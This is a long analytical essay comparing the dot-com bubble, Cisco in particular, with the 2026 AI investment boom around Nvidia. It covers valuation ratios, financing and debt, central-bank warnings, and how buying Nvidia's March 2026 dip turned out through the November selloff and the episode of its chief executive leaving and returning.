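Most accounts date the start of the dot-com boom to August 1995, when Netscape, a sixteen-month-old maker of web browsers, sold shares to the public at $28. The shares closed at $58.25 on their first day of trading. The Nasdaq Composite rose nearly sevenfold between the start of 1995 and 10 March 2000, when it closed at a record 5,048.62. Many of the new internet companies had little revenue and no profit, and they paid their bills by selling shares.

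Telecom companies spent far more than the internet start-ups. A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to competition, and new carriers borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. According to *AI Capex Arms Race* (2026), traffic actually doubled about once a year, and the researcher Andrew Odlyzko traced the 100-day claim to misleading statements by the carrier WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNET.

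Compounding magnified this error. Over two years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 158-fold, while traffic that doubles every year grows fourfold. A carrier that built for the faster rate would have had about 40 times the capacity it needed.

By 2001 customers were using only 5% of the installed fiber capacity, according to the same article. That figure overstates the waste, because most of the cost is in digging the trench, and builders add cheap spare strands while it is open. But new equipment also let each strand carry many more signals, so capacity kept growing even without new digging. Prices collapsed and carriers could not repay their debts. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002, and WorldCom, which had also committed accounting fraud, followed in July.

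The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from 4.75% to 6.5% between June 1999 and May 2000, which made it harder to borrow and to sell shares. The Nasdaq Composite reached its low of 1,114 in October 2002 and did not close above its 2000 record until April 2015.

### Cisco

Cisco made routers and switches, the machines that direct data within and between networks. On 27 March 2000 its shares closed at $80.06, adjusted for later changes in the share count. Cisco was then the most valuable company in the world, at about $550 billion, and its shares traded at roughly 130 times expected earnings.

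Shareholders who buy at a multiple that high can lose money even if the company does well. If the multiple falls from 130 to 20 over ten years, earnings have to grow 6.5-fold, or nearly 21% a year, for the share price to end where it started.

Cisco's managers could not foresee the slump from their orders. Parts were scarce in 2000, so some customers ordered more than they needed, and Cisco stocked up to meet the demand. Late that year, it still expected revenue to grow 50% to 60% in the fiscal year ending in July 2001, but revenue grew 18%. In the quarter ending in April 2001, revenue fell 30% from the previous quarter, and Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory.

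Cisco had also lent customers money to buy its equipment. By late 2000 its loan commitments came to about $2.4 billion, or 13% of a year's revenue. Lucent, another equipment maker, had committed about $8.1 billion. A seller that lends this way can lose both the loan and the customer. Cisco also had to compete with failed companies selling its nearly new machines second-hand. Nvidia's investments in private companies and funds in fiscal 2026 were smaller relative to its sales, at about 8% of revenue.

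Cisco's revenue was almost the same in fiscal 2002 ($18.92 billion) as in fiscal 2000 ($18.93 billion), yet its shares closed at $8.60 in October 2002, 89% below their 2000 record. Almost all of that fall therefore came from investors paying less for each dollar of sales. Cisco's revenue had tripled by fiscal 2025, but its shares did not close above the 2000 record until December 2025.

### Nvidia and Cisco compared

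Cisco's yearly figures in the table are for the fiscal year to July 2000, and Nvidia's are for the year to January 2026.

| | Cisco, 27 March 2000 | Nvidia, 30 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | about $550bn | about $4.0tn |
| Forward P/E | about 130 | 19.3 |
| Market value ÷ yearly revenue | 29 | 19 |
| Revenue growth | 56% | 65% |
| Net income as a share of revenue | 14% | 56% |
| Customers' finances | Established companies, plus many loss-making carriers and start-ups that relied on borrowing and share sales | Very profitable technology companies using up most of their cash, plus AI developers that relied on investors |
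| Investment as a share of American GDP | a little over 1% (telecom companies) | about 2% (the $650bn plans) |

The comparison slightly favors Nvidia because it measures Cisco at its peak and Nvidia after its shares had fallen by a fifth. But even at its October record, Nvidia's multiple was about 33, a quarter of Cisco's.

The two companies look much more alike when measured by sales. Investors paid $29 for each dollar of Cisco's yearly revenue and $19 for each dollar of Nvidia's. Nvidia's P/E was low because it kept 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit. At Cisco's margin of 14%, Nvidia's shares would have cost about 132 times its latest yearly profit instead of 33. Whether Nvidia was cheap in March therefore depended on how long it could sustain such a high margin.

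Investment was heavier in 2026 than in 2000 by most measures. The GDP comparison is rough, since the $650 billion includes data centers abroad and leaves out smaller companies. In February, Todd Castagno of Morgan Stanley expected the largest cloud companies to spend about 34% of their revenue on capital investment in 2026 and 37% in 2028. The ratio was 32% around 2000, according to Tatananni's *Has the AI Bubble Burst Already?*.

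Nvidia's biggest customers were much stronger financially than WorldCom had been, because they could pay for data centers with income from other businesses, such as search and online retail. WorldCom had no such business to pay for its fiber if traffic disappointed. The new data centers were also full, and Microsoft and Alphabet still had to turn some of their own customers away. A shortage of equipment alone wouldn't show that the capacity was being used, since Cisco's equipment was scarce in 2000 even though the networks it was going into stood mostly empty.

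Even when data centers are full, there is some doubt about demand, because AI developers rented much of the computing with investors' money, and some of that money came from the companies selling the computing. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned in November that such circular financing made underlying demand hard to gauge.

### Converging valuations

On 27 March 2026 Capital Economics noted that the valuations of the S&P 500's technology sector and the rest of the index had converged, as they had in the last months of the dot-com bubble. But the firm thought earnings forecasts were evidence against a close comparison with that period, Roytburg reported.

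John Higgins, the firm's chief markets economist, had argued two days earlier that if relative valuation defined a bubble, the bubble had already burst. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites his figures for the technology sector of more than 150% in the early 2000s and nearly 75% at the 2024 peak. The article calls them price-earnings ratios, but they are almost certainly premiums over other shares. A sector with a 150% premium has a price-earnings ratio 2.5 times that of the rest of the market.

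If other valuations stay the same, losing a 150% premium cuts the sector's multiple by 60%, and losing a 75% premium cuts it by 43%, so valuations had less far to fall this time. Rising profits also accounted for much of the later fall in the multiple, whereas in the dot-com crash it fell because share prices collapsed. Convergence alone doesn't show whether profits are rising or share prices are collapsing.

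The earnings forecasts are less reassuring than Capital Economics suggested, because forecasts are often highest just before a slump, as Cisco's were in late 2000. But Capital Economics was right to trust them for the rest of 2026, since Nvidia's revenue roughly doubled.

The firm's view of the bubble varied during the year. In February it said American shares were in the late stages of one, according to Fortune (2026), and in June Higgins saw a sign that the rally had reached its final "blow-off" phase. The March and June arguments are easier to reconcile than they look because they used different measures. The March argument compared technology shares with others, while the June one assessed the whole index using the cyclically adjusted P/E (CAPE), which divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years.

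The CAPE was above 40, a level last seen before the dot-com crash, according to Investing.com's *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* (2026). The forward P/E was about 21, well below its dot-com peak of more than 24. Together, the two ratios imply that expected earnings were nearly twice their ten-year average. The CAPE makes shares look too expensive if earnings stay that high, while the forward P/E makes them look too cheap if earnings fall back. Higgins gave the CAPE more weight because he doubted that the recent growth would last.

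Higgins also compared the CAPE with bond yields. Dividing 1 by a CAPE of 40 gives an earnings yield of 2.5%, barely above the 10-year real yield of about 2.2% in May. Shares therefore offered little extra return for their risk. They looked much worse in early 2000, when the earnings yield was about 2.3% and the real yield was more than 4%.

### Price relative to growth

On 7 April, Goldman Sachs strategists made a more optimistic comparison using the PEG ratio, which divides a share's P/E by its expected growth rate in percent. Lichtenberg reported that the technology sector's PEG had fallen below the global market's for the first time since the low after the dot-com crash, in 2003–05. Peter Oppenheimer, the bank's chief global equity strategist, called this a "technology value opportunity" in a summary by Goldman Sachs (2026).

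Nvidia looked very cheap by this measure. With a P/E of 19.3 and expected growth of about 70%, its PEG was roughly 0.3, compared with about 1 for the S&P 500. Cisco's PEG in March 2000 was above 2, even using the 60% growth its managers later forecast.

The PEG ratio ignores how long growth will last. Suppose two companies both have a P/E of 20. One will grow its earnings 40% next year and then stop, and the other will grow them 20% a year for ten years. The first looks cheaper because its PEG is 0.5, half that of the second. But after ten years, its earnings will be 1.4 times today's level, while the second company's will be more than six times.

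The comparison with 2003–05 has the same problem, because the same PEG ratio can appear at opposite ends of a business cycle. Technology companies were then recovering from a collapse in profits, so their earnings had plenty of room to rise. In April 2026 profits were at a record after several years of rapid growth.

By August, Oppenheimer's team had become more cautious. They wrote that technology had no apparent valuation bubble but that "there may be an earnings bubble", according to Investing.com's *Goldman* (2026). The five largest American stocks had a forward P/E only slightly above that of the other 495 in the S&P 500, and the premium on software shares worldwide was about 20%, compared with nearly 200% around 2000. But ten-year earnings growth had risen well above its 2000 peak.

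### When profits are at a peak

A low P/E gives little protection if earnings are about to fall. Micron traded at about five times its annual earnings in mid-2018. Its shares lost about half their value by the end of that year, and its earnings per share fell by roughly three quarters over the next two fiscal years. Investors often pay low multiples for cyclical companies at the peak of the cycle because they expect earnings to drop.

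The same could happen to Nvidia. If a slump cut its revenue by 40% and competition cut its net margin from 56% to 40%, earnings per share would fall by 57%, from the $8.55 analysts expected in March to about $3.66. The 30 March price of $165.17 would then be 45 times earnings. If investors still paid only 20 times earnings, the shares would be worth about $73, a further fall of 56%. Even in this severe scenario, Nvidia's net margin would be nearly three times Cisco's in 2000.

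Accounting can also make an investment boom look more profitable than it is. A cloud company that buys $6 billion of servers and depreciates them over six years deducts $1 billion from its profit in the first year. The seller records all the revenue immediately and, at Nvidia's net margin, earns about $3.4 billion. Together the two companies report $2.4 billion more profit that year, even if no customer has yet paid to use the servers. If the buying stops, the seller no longer earns this profit, but the buyer must still deduct depreciation on the servers it already bought.

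Higgins thought that the bubble might be in chip companies' earnings rather than in what investors paid for those earnings. A fall in earnings was a real danger for the whole index, as Goldman Sachs estimated that AI investment would account for about 40% of the growth in the S&P 500's earnings per share in 2026. But in March Higgins saw "no sign of such a retreat" in profits, and Nvidia's results through October showed none.

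### Share listings and debt

In the spring, optimists pointed out that two familiar signs of a bubble were missing. Lichtenberg reported that far fewer American companies were going public than before the dot-com crash, when about 500 did so in a single year. Oppenheimer said that technology companies' debt ratios had risen but were still fairly low. Both points were correct at the time but became much weaker within months.

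In early June Choe described AI companies as racing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI had just filed confidential paperwork to do so, and SpaceX, the rocket company that also owned the AI developer xAI, was expected to list within days. Investors asked for twice as many SpaceX shares as were on offer, but the price later fell from its early highs, according to Portfolio Adviser's *2026 AI mega-IPOs*. Anthropic also listed later in the year.

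The number of new listings in 2026 understates their scale, because a few of the companies were enormous. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counted 476 listings in 1999, which raised about $65 billion, or roughly 0.4% of the American stock market's value. Matching that share in 2026 would have meant raising well over $200 billion. A handful of companies the size of SpaceX could raise much of that.

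Portfolio Adviser noted that heavy share issuance has often come before weak returns, though it may not cause them. Founders and early investors prefer to sell when prices are high, so a rush of listings suggests that well-informed people think it is a good time to sell. But the companies also badly needed cash for computing, so their listings are harder to interpret than those of 1999. The ECB's November review included a study of large listings, and Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026) reported its warning that a wave of them could signal "late-cycle exuberance".

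The growth in debt is even clearer. Companies issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 up to 1 October, according to Bank of England figures reported in *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026). In November the Bank expected the largest cloud companies' AI-related bond sales to more than double to over $305 billion for the year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It put those companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

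The $4 trillion includes both borrowing and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, which companies may have to honor even if AI revenue disappoints. Oppenheimer's ratio measured only debt on the books in April, so it excluded these commitments and any later borrowing. The largest borrowers still had far more profit to repay lenders with than WorldCom or Global Crossing ever had. Specialist AI clouds and developers that have no older business to fall back on resemble those two companies more closely.

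### Useful networks, poor investments

Some defenders of AI spending argue, with good reason, that even an overbuilt network eventually becomes useful. *AI Capex Arms Race* points out that the fiber from the 1990s eventually ran at capacity, though only after a decade and several dozen bankruptcies. Cheap fiber later helped carry streaming video and cloud computing.

Most of those who benefited from the networks had not paid to build them. Global Crossing listed assets of about $22 billion when it went bankrupt, and an investor from Singapore later bought just over 60% of the reorganized company for $250 million. If a network costs $10 billion to build and earns $300 million a year, its builder gets a 3% return, but someone who buys it out of bankruptcy for $1 billion gets 30%. Customers also gain, because the new owner can charge low prices and still earn a good return.

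Oppenheimer made the same point about steam engines, railways and personal computers, whose builders often earned low returns while other companies profited from what they built. If AI follows that pattern, it could transform the economy and still disappoint shareholders in the companies that own the data centers. Nvidia gets paid when it delivers the chips, so it would keep the profit on past sales but lose future orders.

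Unused fiber-optic cable from 2000 was still valuable in 2010, but a data center chip from 2026 will probably be obsolete long before 2036, so its owner has less time to wait for demand to catch up. This would help Nvidia in one way, because a glut of old chips would compete with its new ones for only a few years. Data center buildings and power connections last much longer, and a future owner might buy them cheaply.

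### What central banks and the IMF concluded

Two weeks before Nvidia's October record, the International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) warned that investors were paying well above fundamental value for risky assets. The IMF also found that the American market was more concentrated in a few companies than in the dot-com period, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). Concentration doesn't prove that the largest companies' shares are overpriced, since very profitable companies should be worth more than others.

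In August 2026, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues at the ECB addressed the comparison in *The AI boom*. They noted that the cyclically adjusted price-to-earnings ratio (CAPE) for American shares was close to its historical peak. They argued that a correction could be severe whether valuations were rational or speculative, according to InvestmentNews' *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* (2026).

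A rational price can collapse because it is an average of very different outcomes. If a share has a one-in-four chance of being worth $400 and a three-in-four chance of being worth $80, a fair price is $160. The share will still lose half its value three times out of four, so a later crash would not show that buyers had been foolish.

The ECB economists also thought governments and central banks had much less room to soften a crash than in 2001, when the Federal Reserve cut its rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in a year. Technology shares still fell for most of the next year, so the cuts are better thought of as protection for the wider economy. The economists called the timing of a correction "unknowable in advance", according to Investing.com's *AI market correction is coming, ECB blog predicts*.

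By November, official warnings had moved from share prices towards profits and borrowing. The ECB wrote that valuations depended on "very ambitious earnings expectations". The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reported that the bank saw cheaper AI models and financing concerns as possible threats to them. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It also found that AI investment had supported global growth and that the year's repeated swings in expectations about AI profits had done little damage to other markets.

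Central banks have reason to warn early, because the public will blame them more for missing a crisis than for predicting one that never comes. Their warnings are therefore a poor guide to when shares will fall. The warnings are more useful on debt, because central banks can see more of the lending than most investors can. Debt is also where the resemblance to 2000 had grown since March.

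## The case for buying the fall, and how it turned out

Someone who bought Nvidia shares at the close on 30 March 2026 was up 43% by the middle of May but down about 16% by 4 December. The same money in an S&P 500 fund was up about 15% by December. The investors and strategists who recommended buying that spring mostly argued that technology shares had become cheap while profits kept growing. Nvidia's profits grew even faster than analysts had forecast, but its shares became far cheaper relative to those profits.

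### The arguments for buying

Art Hogan, chief market strategist at B. Riley Wealth, pointed out that Nvidia's price-to-earnings multiple had dropped below the market's. Suppose two companies both trade at 20 times expected earnings. If those earnings double at the first company and rise by a fifth at the second, and both multiples stay at 20, the first company's shares gain 100% and the second's gain 20%. A buyer of Nvidia could therefore profit from its earnings growth without a recovery in the multiple, as long as the multiple stopped falling.

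Robert Edwards, chief investment officer at Edwards Asset Management, made a broader case for big technology companies. He told Roytburg that they had strong balance sheets and real growth, and that their earnings yields had come to resemble Treasury yields. Nvidia's earnings yield, 1 divided by its multiple of 19.6, was 5.1%, and the 10-year Treasury yield was 4.43%. Because a company's earnings can grow while a bond's interest is fixed, a share that starts with the same yield as a bond should do better if the earnings last.

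This comparison is flawed because bondholders receive their interest, while shareholders receive only what a company has left to pay out. The four big spenders were putting most of their cash into data centers.

Michael Wilson of Morgan Stanley wrote on 6 April that the S&P 500 was "carving out a low", Lichtenberg reported. Wilson's main evidence was the 18% fall in the index's forward P/E. Larger falls had been rare without a recession or sharp increases in interest rates, and he expected neither. He also compared the Magnificent Seven, at about 24 times expected earnings, with makers of consumer staples such as food and soap, at 22 times. The technology companies' earnings were growing more than three times as fast. The main danger he named was a 10-year Treasury yield above 4.50%.

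Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs published his case for a "technology value opportunity" the next day. Technology shares had just had one of their worst spells against the rest of the global market since the early 1970s. The sector's forward P/E had fallen below that of industrial companies and both groups of consumer companies. These comparisons only show that technology was cheap relative to other shares, which may themselves have been too expensive.

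Nvidia closed at $177.64 on the day of Wilson's note and $178.10 on the day of Oppenheimer's, both about 8% above its March low.

### Why others waited

Roytburg's headline on 29 March, that no one was jumping in yet, was too strong, since investors had just put large sums into American equity funds. But investors had good reasons to hold back. Shares had fallen on Friday 27 March even though President Trump had just extended his deadline for strikes on Iran. Investors had apparently stopped trading on his statements and were watching whether the fighting continued.

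A valuation also depends on assumptions about the next few years, and the war made those hard to choose. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz drew attention to other weak points, especially the supply of chips from Taiwan. America had no strategic reserve of semiconductors like the one it has for oil. An investor who saw even a small chance of a conflict over Taiwan could reasonably value Nvidia below what a P/E comparison suggested.

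Capital Economics warned that a long war could take the S&P 500 to 6,000, only 6% below that Friday's close, and expected a recovery later in the year. Investors who trusted both forecasts had little to gain from waiting to buy, unless they thought they could tell when prices had reached their low.

David Royal of Thrivent kept most of his large technology holdings and said he would consider adding Nvidia if it became cheaper. Thrivent's advisers were also telling clients to move some money from shares into bonds, for a reason unrelated to AI. After three years of large gains, a client who meant to keep 65% of a portfolio in shares could easily have 70%.

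A buyer who waited for the ceasefire paid about 10% more, because Nvidia closed at $182.08 on 8 April. The stock did not fall below its March low until mid-November.

### Nvidia's earlier falls

Another argument for buying was that after each fall of 20% since the start of 2023, Nvidia's shares had set a new record within six months.

The claim is true, but it rests on very few cases. By closing prices, only two such falls came before this one, in the summer of 2024 and in early 2025. Intraday prices add two more, in the autumn of 2023 and the spring of 2024. If the chance of a quick recovery were one in two, two in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. Four in a row would happen one time in sixteen, but that assumes the recoveries were independent. All four took place during the same AI boom, so whatever lifted the shares after one fall was probably still lifting them after the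 next.

The starting date matters even more. A count that begins in January 2023 leaves out a much larger fall in Nvidia's shares that ended less than three months earlier, in October 2022. The table adds that fall and the one before it. Their sizes are compounded from the monthly returns in *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) — Price History*. This method slightly understates them because the highest and lowest prices rarely come on the last day of a month.

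| Fall | Size | From old high to new high |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2018 | −52% | 19 months |
| November 2021 to September 2022 | −63% | 18 months |
| June to August 2024 | −27% | 4 months |
| January to April 2025 | −37% | just under 6 months |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | −20% | just under 6 months |

The 19-month figure is also based on month-end prices. Measured by daily prices, Nvidia still took more than 16 months to set a new record, which it did briefly in February 2020 before the pandemic pushed the shares down again.

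Including the two older falls, Nvidia had recovered within six months from two of the four falls before March 2026. Someone who bought at the end of October 2018, after the shares had fallen 25% in a month, lost 37% by the end of the year. Someone who bought at the end of January 2022, also after a 25% fall, lost half their money in eight months. After a 20% fall, the shares were sometimes at their low and sometimes had more than half of the decline still to come, and investors could not tell which from the price alone.

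An investor who ignores the falls before 2023 is left with two or four cases, too few to support a rule. There is still a case for ignoring the older falls, because Nvidia then depended much more on video games and cryptocurrency mining and had nothing like its later profits.

### From the March low to the October record

The March fall followed the pattern, and Nvidia set a new record on 24 April, only 25 days after the low. The table tracks a purchase at the 30 March close. The S&P 500 closed that day at about 6,343, based on its 0.4% fall from Friday's close. Including dividends would add less than half a percentage point to Nvidia's return.

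| Date | Nvidia | Change since 30 March | S&P 500 | Change since 30 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | $182.08 | +10% | 6,782.81 | +7% |
| 15 April | $198.87 | +20% | – | – |
| 14 May | $235.74 | +43% | – | – |
| 6 October (Nvidia's intraday high) | $243.37 | +47% | about 7,800 | +23% |
| 12 November | $166.19 | +1% | 7,592.40 | +20% |
| 18 November | about $151 | −9% | 7,323.63 | +15% |
| 19 November | $145.98 | −12% | 7,175.83 | +13% |
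| 20 November | about $125.50 | −24% | about 6,900 | +9% |
| 4 December | about $138.80 | −16% | 7,297.07 | +15% |

Nvidia's shares rose for 11 sessions in a row to 15 April, according to Stock Alarm's prices. Hopes of peace and then the ceasefire started the rally, but half of the gain came after the close on 8 April, when Nvidia was already above its pre-war price. Relief about the war can't easily explain that half, so investors were apparently also dropping some of the doubts that had held the shares down since the autumn.

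The shares reached $235.74 on 14 May, according to ConvexTrade's *Nvidia (NVDA) in 2026*, and started to slip before the company's next results. On 20 May Nvidia (2026) reported revenue about $3.6 billion above its own forecast. It also approved another $80 billion of share buybacks and raised its quarterly dividend from one cent to 25. The shares fell 1.8% the next day and 1.9% the day after, based on prices in StatMuse (2026). They had risen 35% in less than two months, so investors had probably already priced in good results, as in February. By June the shares had closed as low as $200.42.

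Unlike earlier results, the August results addressed the main doubt, which was about later years. Revenue beat analysts' estimates by $4 billion, but the shares at first dipped in after-hours trading. They then climbed more than 5% during the conference call, Fortune (2026) reported. Nvidia took the rare step of forecasting 70% growth for fiscal 2028, which suggested that the feared slump would come later.

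In September the board added $150 billion to Nvidia's buyback program, the largest increase in history, and on 6 October the shares reached $243.37. 金融界's *英伟达再创历史新高，冲击全球首家6万亿美元市值纪录* (2026) attributed the rise to the growth forecast and the buyback, and noted that money was flowing back into chipmakers and other large technology companies. Nvidia was then worth $5.86 trillion and had contributed more than any other company to the S&P 500's rise that year.

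The 30 March purchase looked excellent at that point because Nvidia's expected earnings had risen by about two thirds, from $8.55 a share to a little over $14. This rise produced the entire gain, since the forward P/E had fallen from 19.3 at the March low to about 17.

### The November selloff

Nvidia's shares then lost nearly half their value in just over six weeks. Some of the loss came from doubts about AI spending and some from trouble in the company's leadership, and the timing helps to separate the two. Several prices in the next table are estimated from reported percentage changes.

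| Period | Nvidia's price | Change | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 30 October | about $240 to $205 | −14.5% | Big technology companies report results |
| 30 October to 11 November | about $205 to $174 | −15% | A 9.2% drop on 5 November; news on 8 November that the board would investigate Jensen Huang |
| 11 to 20 November | about $174 to $125.50 | −28% | Huang resigns; strong results; wider selling of AI shares |
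| 20 to 23 November | about $125.50 to $164 | +31% | The board reinstates Huang |
| 23 November to 4 December | about $164 to $138.80 | −16% | Senate hearing; OpenAI's revenue disappoints; Nvidia delays a filing |

According to the dates in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Ends at $145.98 as Shares Hit a Fresh 52-Week Low* (2026), the first 14.5% of the fall and the 9.2% drop on 5 November came before the news about Huang. Alphabet also had its record one-day fall in October. Nvidia's decline at that stage seems to reflect the same doubts as in February and March, but on a larger scale and with the 10-year Treasury yield around 5%.

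Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November and left the board. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Nvidia's shares fell as much as 14% at the open but closed only 4.3% lower, at $166.19, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Shares in Nvidia's rivals Advanced Micro Devices and Broadcom each rose more than 5%. Investors evidently expected customers to keep buying chips and thought some might buy them elsewhere. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital, told Xinhua that "the demand for the chips is not going down."

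On 17 November Nvidia reported strong results and gave a forecast for the next quarter that beat Wall Street's targets (Oreskovic, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*, 2026). It also raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75% (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026). With fiscal 2027 revenue expected to be roughly $424 billion, that growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $742 billion. Forecasts in March had implied about $530 billion.

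The shares fell about 3% the next day and another 3% the day after. Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, had told investors on the results call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and some traders suspected that investors were selling other AI shares to raise money for the offering. Either factor could have outweighed the good results, and it is hard to say which did.

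On Friday 20 November Nvidia's shares fell 14%. Reports of the S&P 500's fall that day range from 3% to almost 4%. Nvidia probably made up a little over 5% of the index by then, so its drop accounted for about 0.7 percentage points, or less than a quarter of the index's fall. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.6% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average about 2%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Drops Nearly 4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Market Selloff* (2026) took this gap as a sign that investors were abandoning AI positions in particular.

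The board reversed itself on Monday 23 November and reinstated Huang after pressure from President Trump and several technology executives. The shares jumped about 31%, adding nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's market value. Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*, treated that gain as a measure of Huang's worth to investors.

A trillion dollars is probably too high. If Huang were worth that much, his resignation should have cut the shares by about 24% at once, but they lost 4.3%, or about $180 billion. The S&P 500 was also up almost 5% by noon on the day he returned, so part of Nvidia's jump was a rebound in the whole market after a very bad week. The 4.3% fall may understate his value, though, because some investors may have expected on 12 November that the board would soon change its mind. By 20 November the board had twice ruled that out, and regulators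 were reportedly looking into Nvidia's accounts.

The rebound after Huang's reinstatement gives a rough upper limit for the damage from the change of chief executive. Nvidia lost about $48 a share between 11 and 20 November and regained about $39 of this on 23 November. Even if the whole rebound was due to Huang's return, the shares were still about $75 below their October record.

The rally did not last. Nvidia fell on Tuesday and was down another 7% early on Wednesday. ABC News' *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%* (2026) reported that memory makers and the AI cloud company CoreWeave fell about 10% that morning, and that Anthropic traded at about $79, below the $83 at which it had sold shares days earlier. The market recovered most of Wednesday's early losses, and KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026) reported that the week was the best for American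 shares in more than a year. Such large swings in both directions, with little new information about chip sales, suggest that investors were very unsure what AI companies were worth.

### The delayed filing and OpenAI's revenue

Nvidia's shares fell 7.8% on Friday 4 December, to about $138.80, after the news site Semafor reported that the company would miss that day's deadline for its quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The day before, senators had asked Huang hostile questions about Nvidia chips that ended up in China.

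Nvidia normally files its quarterly report, or 10-Q, on the day it announces its results. The report contains the full accounts behind those results. After the market closed on Friday, the company confirmed that the filing was delayed and disclosed "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). A material weakness is a flaw that could let a significant error in the accounts go unnoticed. Nvidia's audit committee had decided that investors could no longer rely on what management and the outside auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had concluded about those controls in the last annual report.

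Nvidia gave no sign that its reported figures were wrong, which Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson thought removed the bigger risk. The company said it was still checking certain shipments in Taiwan and whether they affected its accounts. It planned to file within the extension period, usually five days. Its shares lost another 3.5% in after-hours trading. Nvidia had also missed a filing deadline in 2006, and afterwards restated three years of accounts because of errors in recording employees' share options.

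News about AI demand was also bad that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. The shortfall revived the worry, raised on Microsoft's January call, about whether OpenAI could pay for the computing it had ordered.

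The moves in other chipmakers' shares suggest that AI demand was the larger cause. On 12 November, when the bad news was about Nvidia alone, its rivals' shares rose. On 4 December, with an hour of trading left, Nvidia and Broadcom were each down 8.1% and Advanced Micro Devices was down 7.8%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). A late filing at Nvidia gives investors little reason to sell its competitors' shares. More shares in the S&P 500 were rising than falling, so this was not a general panic.

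### The March arguments in hindsight

The argument about profits held up very well. By 18 November, analysts expected Nvidia to earn about $14.50 a share over the next 12 months, 70% more than they had forecast in late March. Some of the increase came from the 12-month period now running to late 2027, but most of it reflected sales that nobody had forecast in the spring.

The argument that Nvidia's shares were cheap relative to expected earnings failed because the multiple fell further. Stock Analysis put the forward P/E at 10.4 on 18 November. At the 4 December price and the same expected earnings, it would be about 9.6, half the March multiple of 19.3, when Hogan and others called the shares cheap. At the March multiple, those earnings would have made a share worth about $280. The figures come from different data firms, so the exact size of the fall in the multiple is uncertain, but no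 plausible correction would turn it into a rise.

| Period | Price | Forward P/E | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March to 6 October | +47% | −12% | +67% |
| 6 October to 18 November | −38% | −39% | +1% |
| 30 March to 4 December | −16% | −51% | +70% |

A multiple below 10 for a company that forecasts 75% growth makes sense only if investors distrust the forecast or expect profits to fall sharply afterwards. They had the same worry in March. Buyers who thought the low multiple already reflected this worry could not know how much further the multiple could fall, because it has no fixed minimum.

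The result of buying also depended on events that the arguments made in March did not cover. None of those arguments relied on a ceasefire in early April, and the same reasoning would have looked poor for months if the war had spread. An analyst studying P/E ratios also could not have foreseen that Nvidia would lose and regain its chief executive in November. It would be unfair to credit the reasoning for the ceasefire or fault it for the events of November.

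Still, Huang's resignation does not explain why Nvidia's shares did worse than the index. On 11 November, the day before he left, someone who had bought Nvidia at the March low was up 5%, while the S&P 500 had gained 20%. The board's investigation may already have widened that gap, but the broader fall in AI shares had begun weeks earlier.

Wilson's forecast for the index was the most accurate. The S&P 500 was still about 9% above its March low on 20 November, and on 4 December it was about 10% above its close on the day after his note. He was too worried about interest rates, at least through early December. The 10-year yield was above 4.50% by 20 May, the danger he had warned about, but the index still set a record in early June.

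Nvidia's shares reached a 20% fall again in early November. For the rule that they recover from such a fall within six months to hold, they would have to set a new record by about early May 2027. That is harder this time, because it would take a rise of 73% from the close on 4 December.
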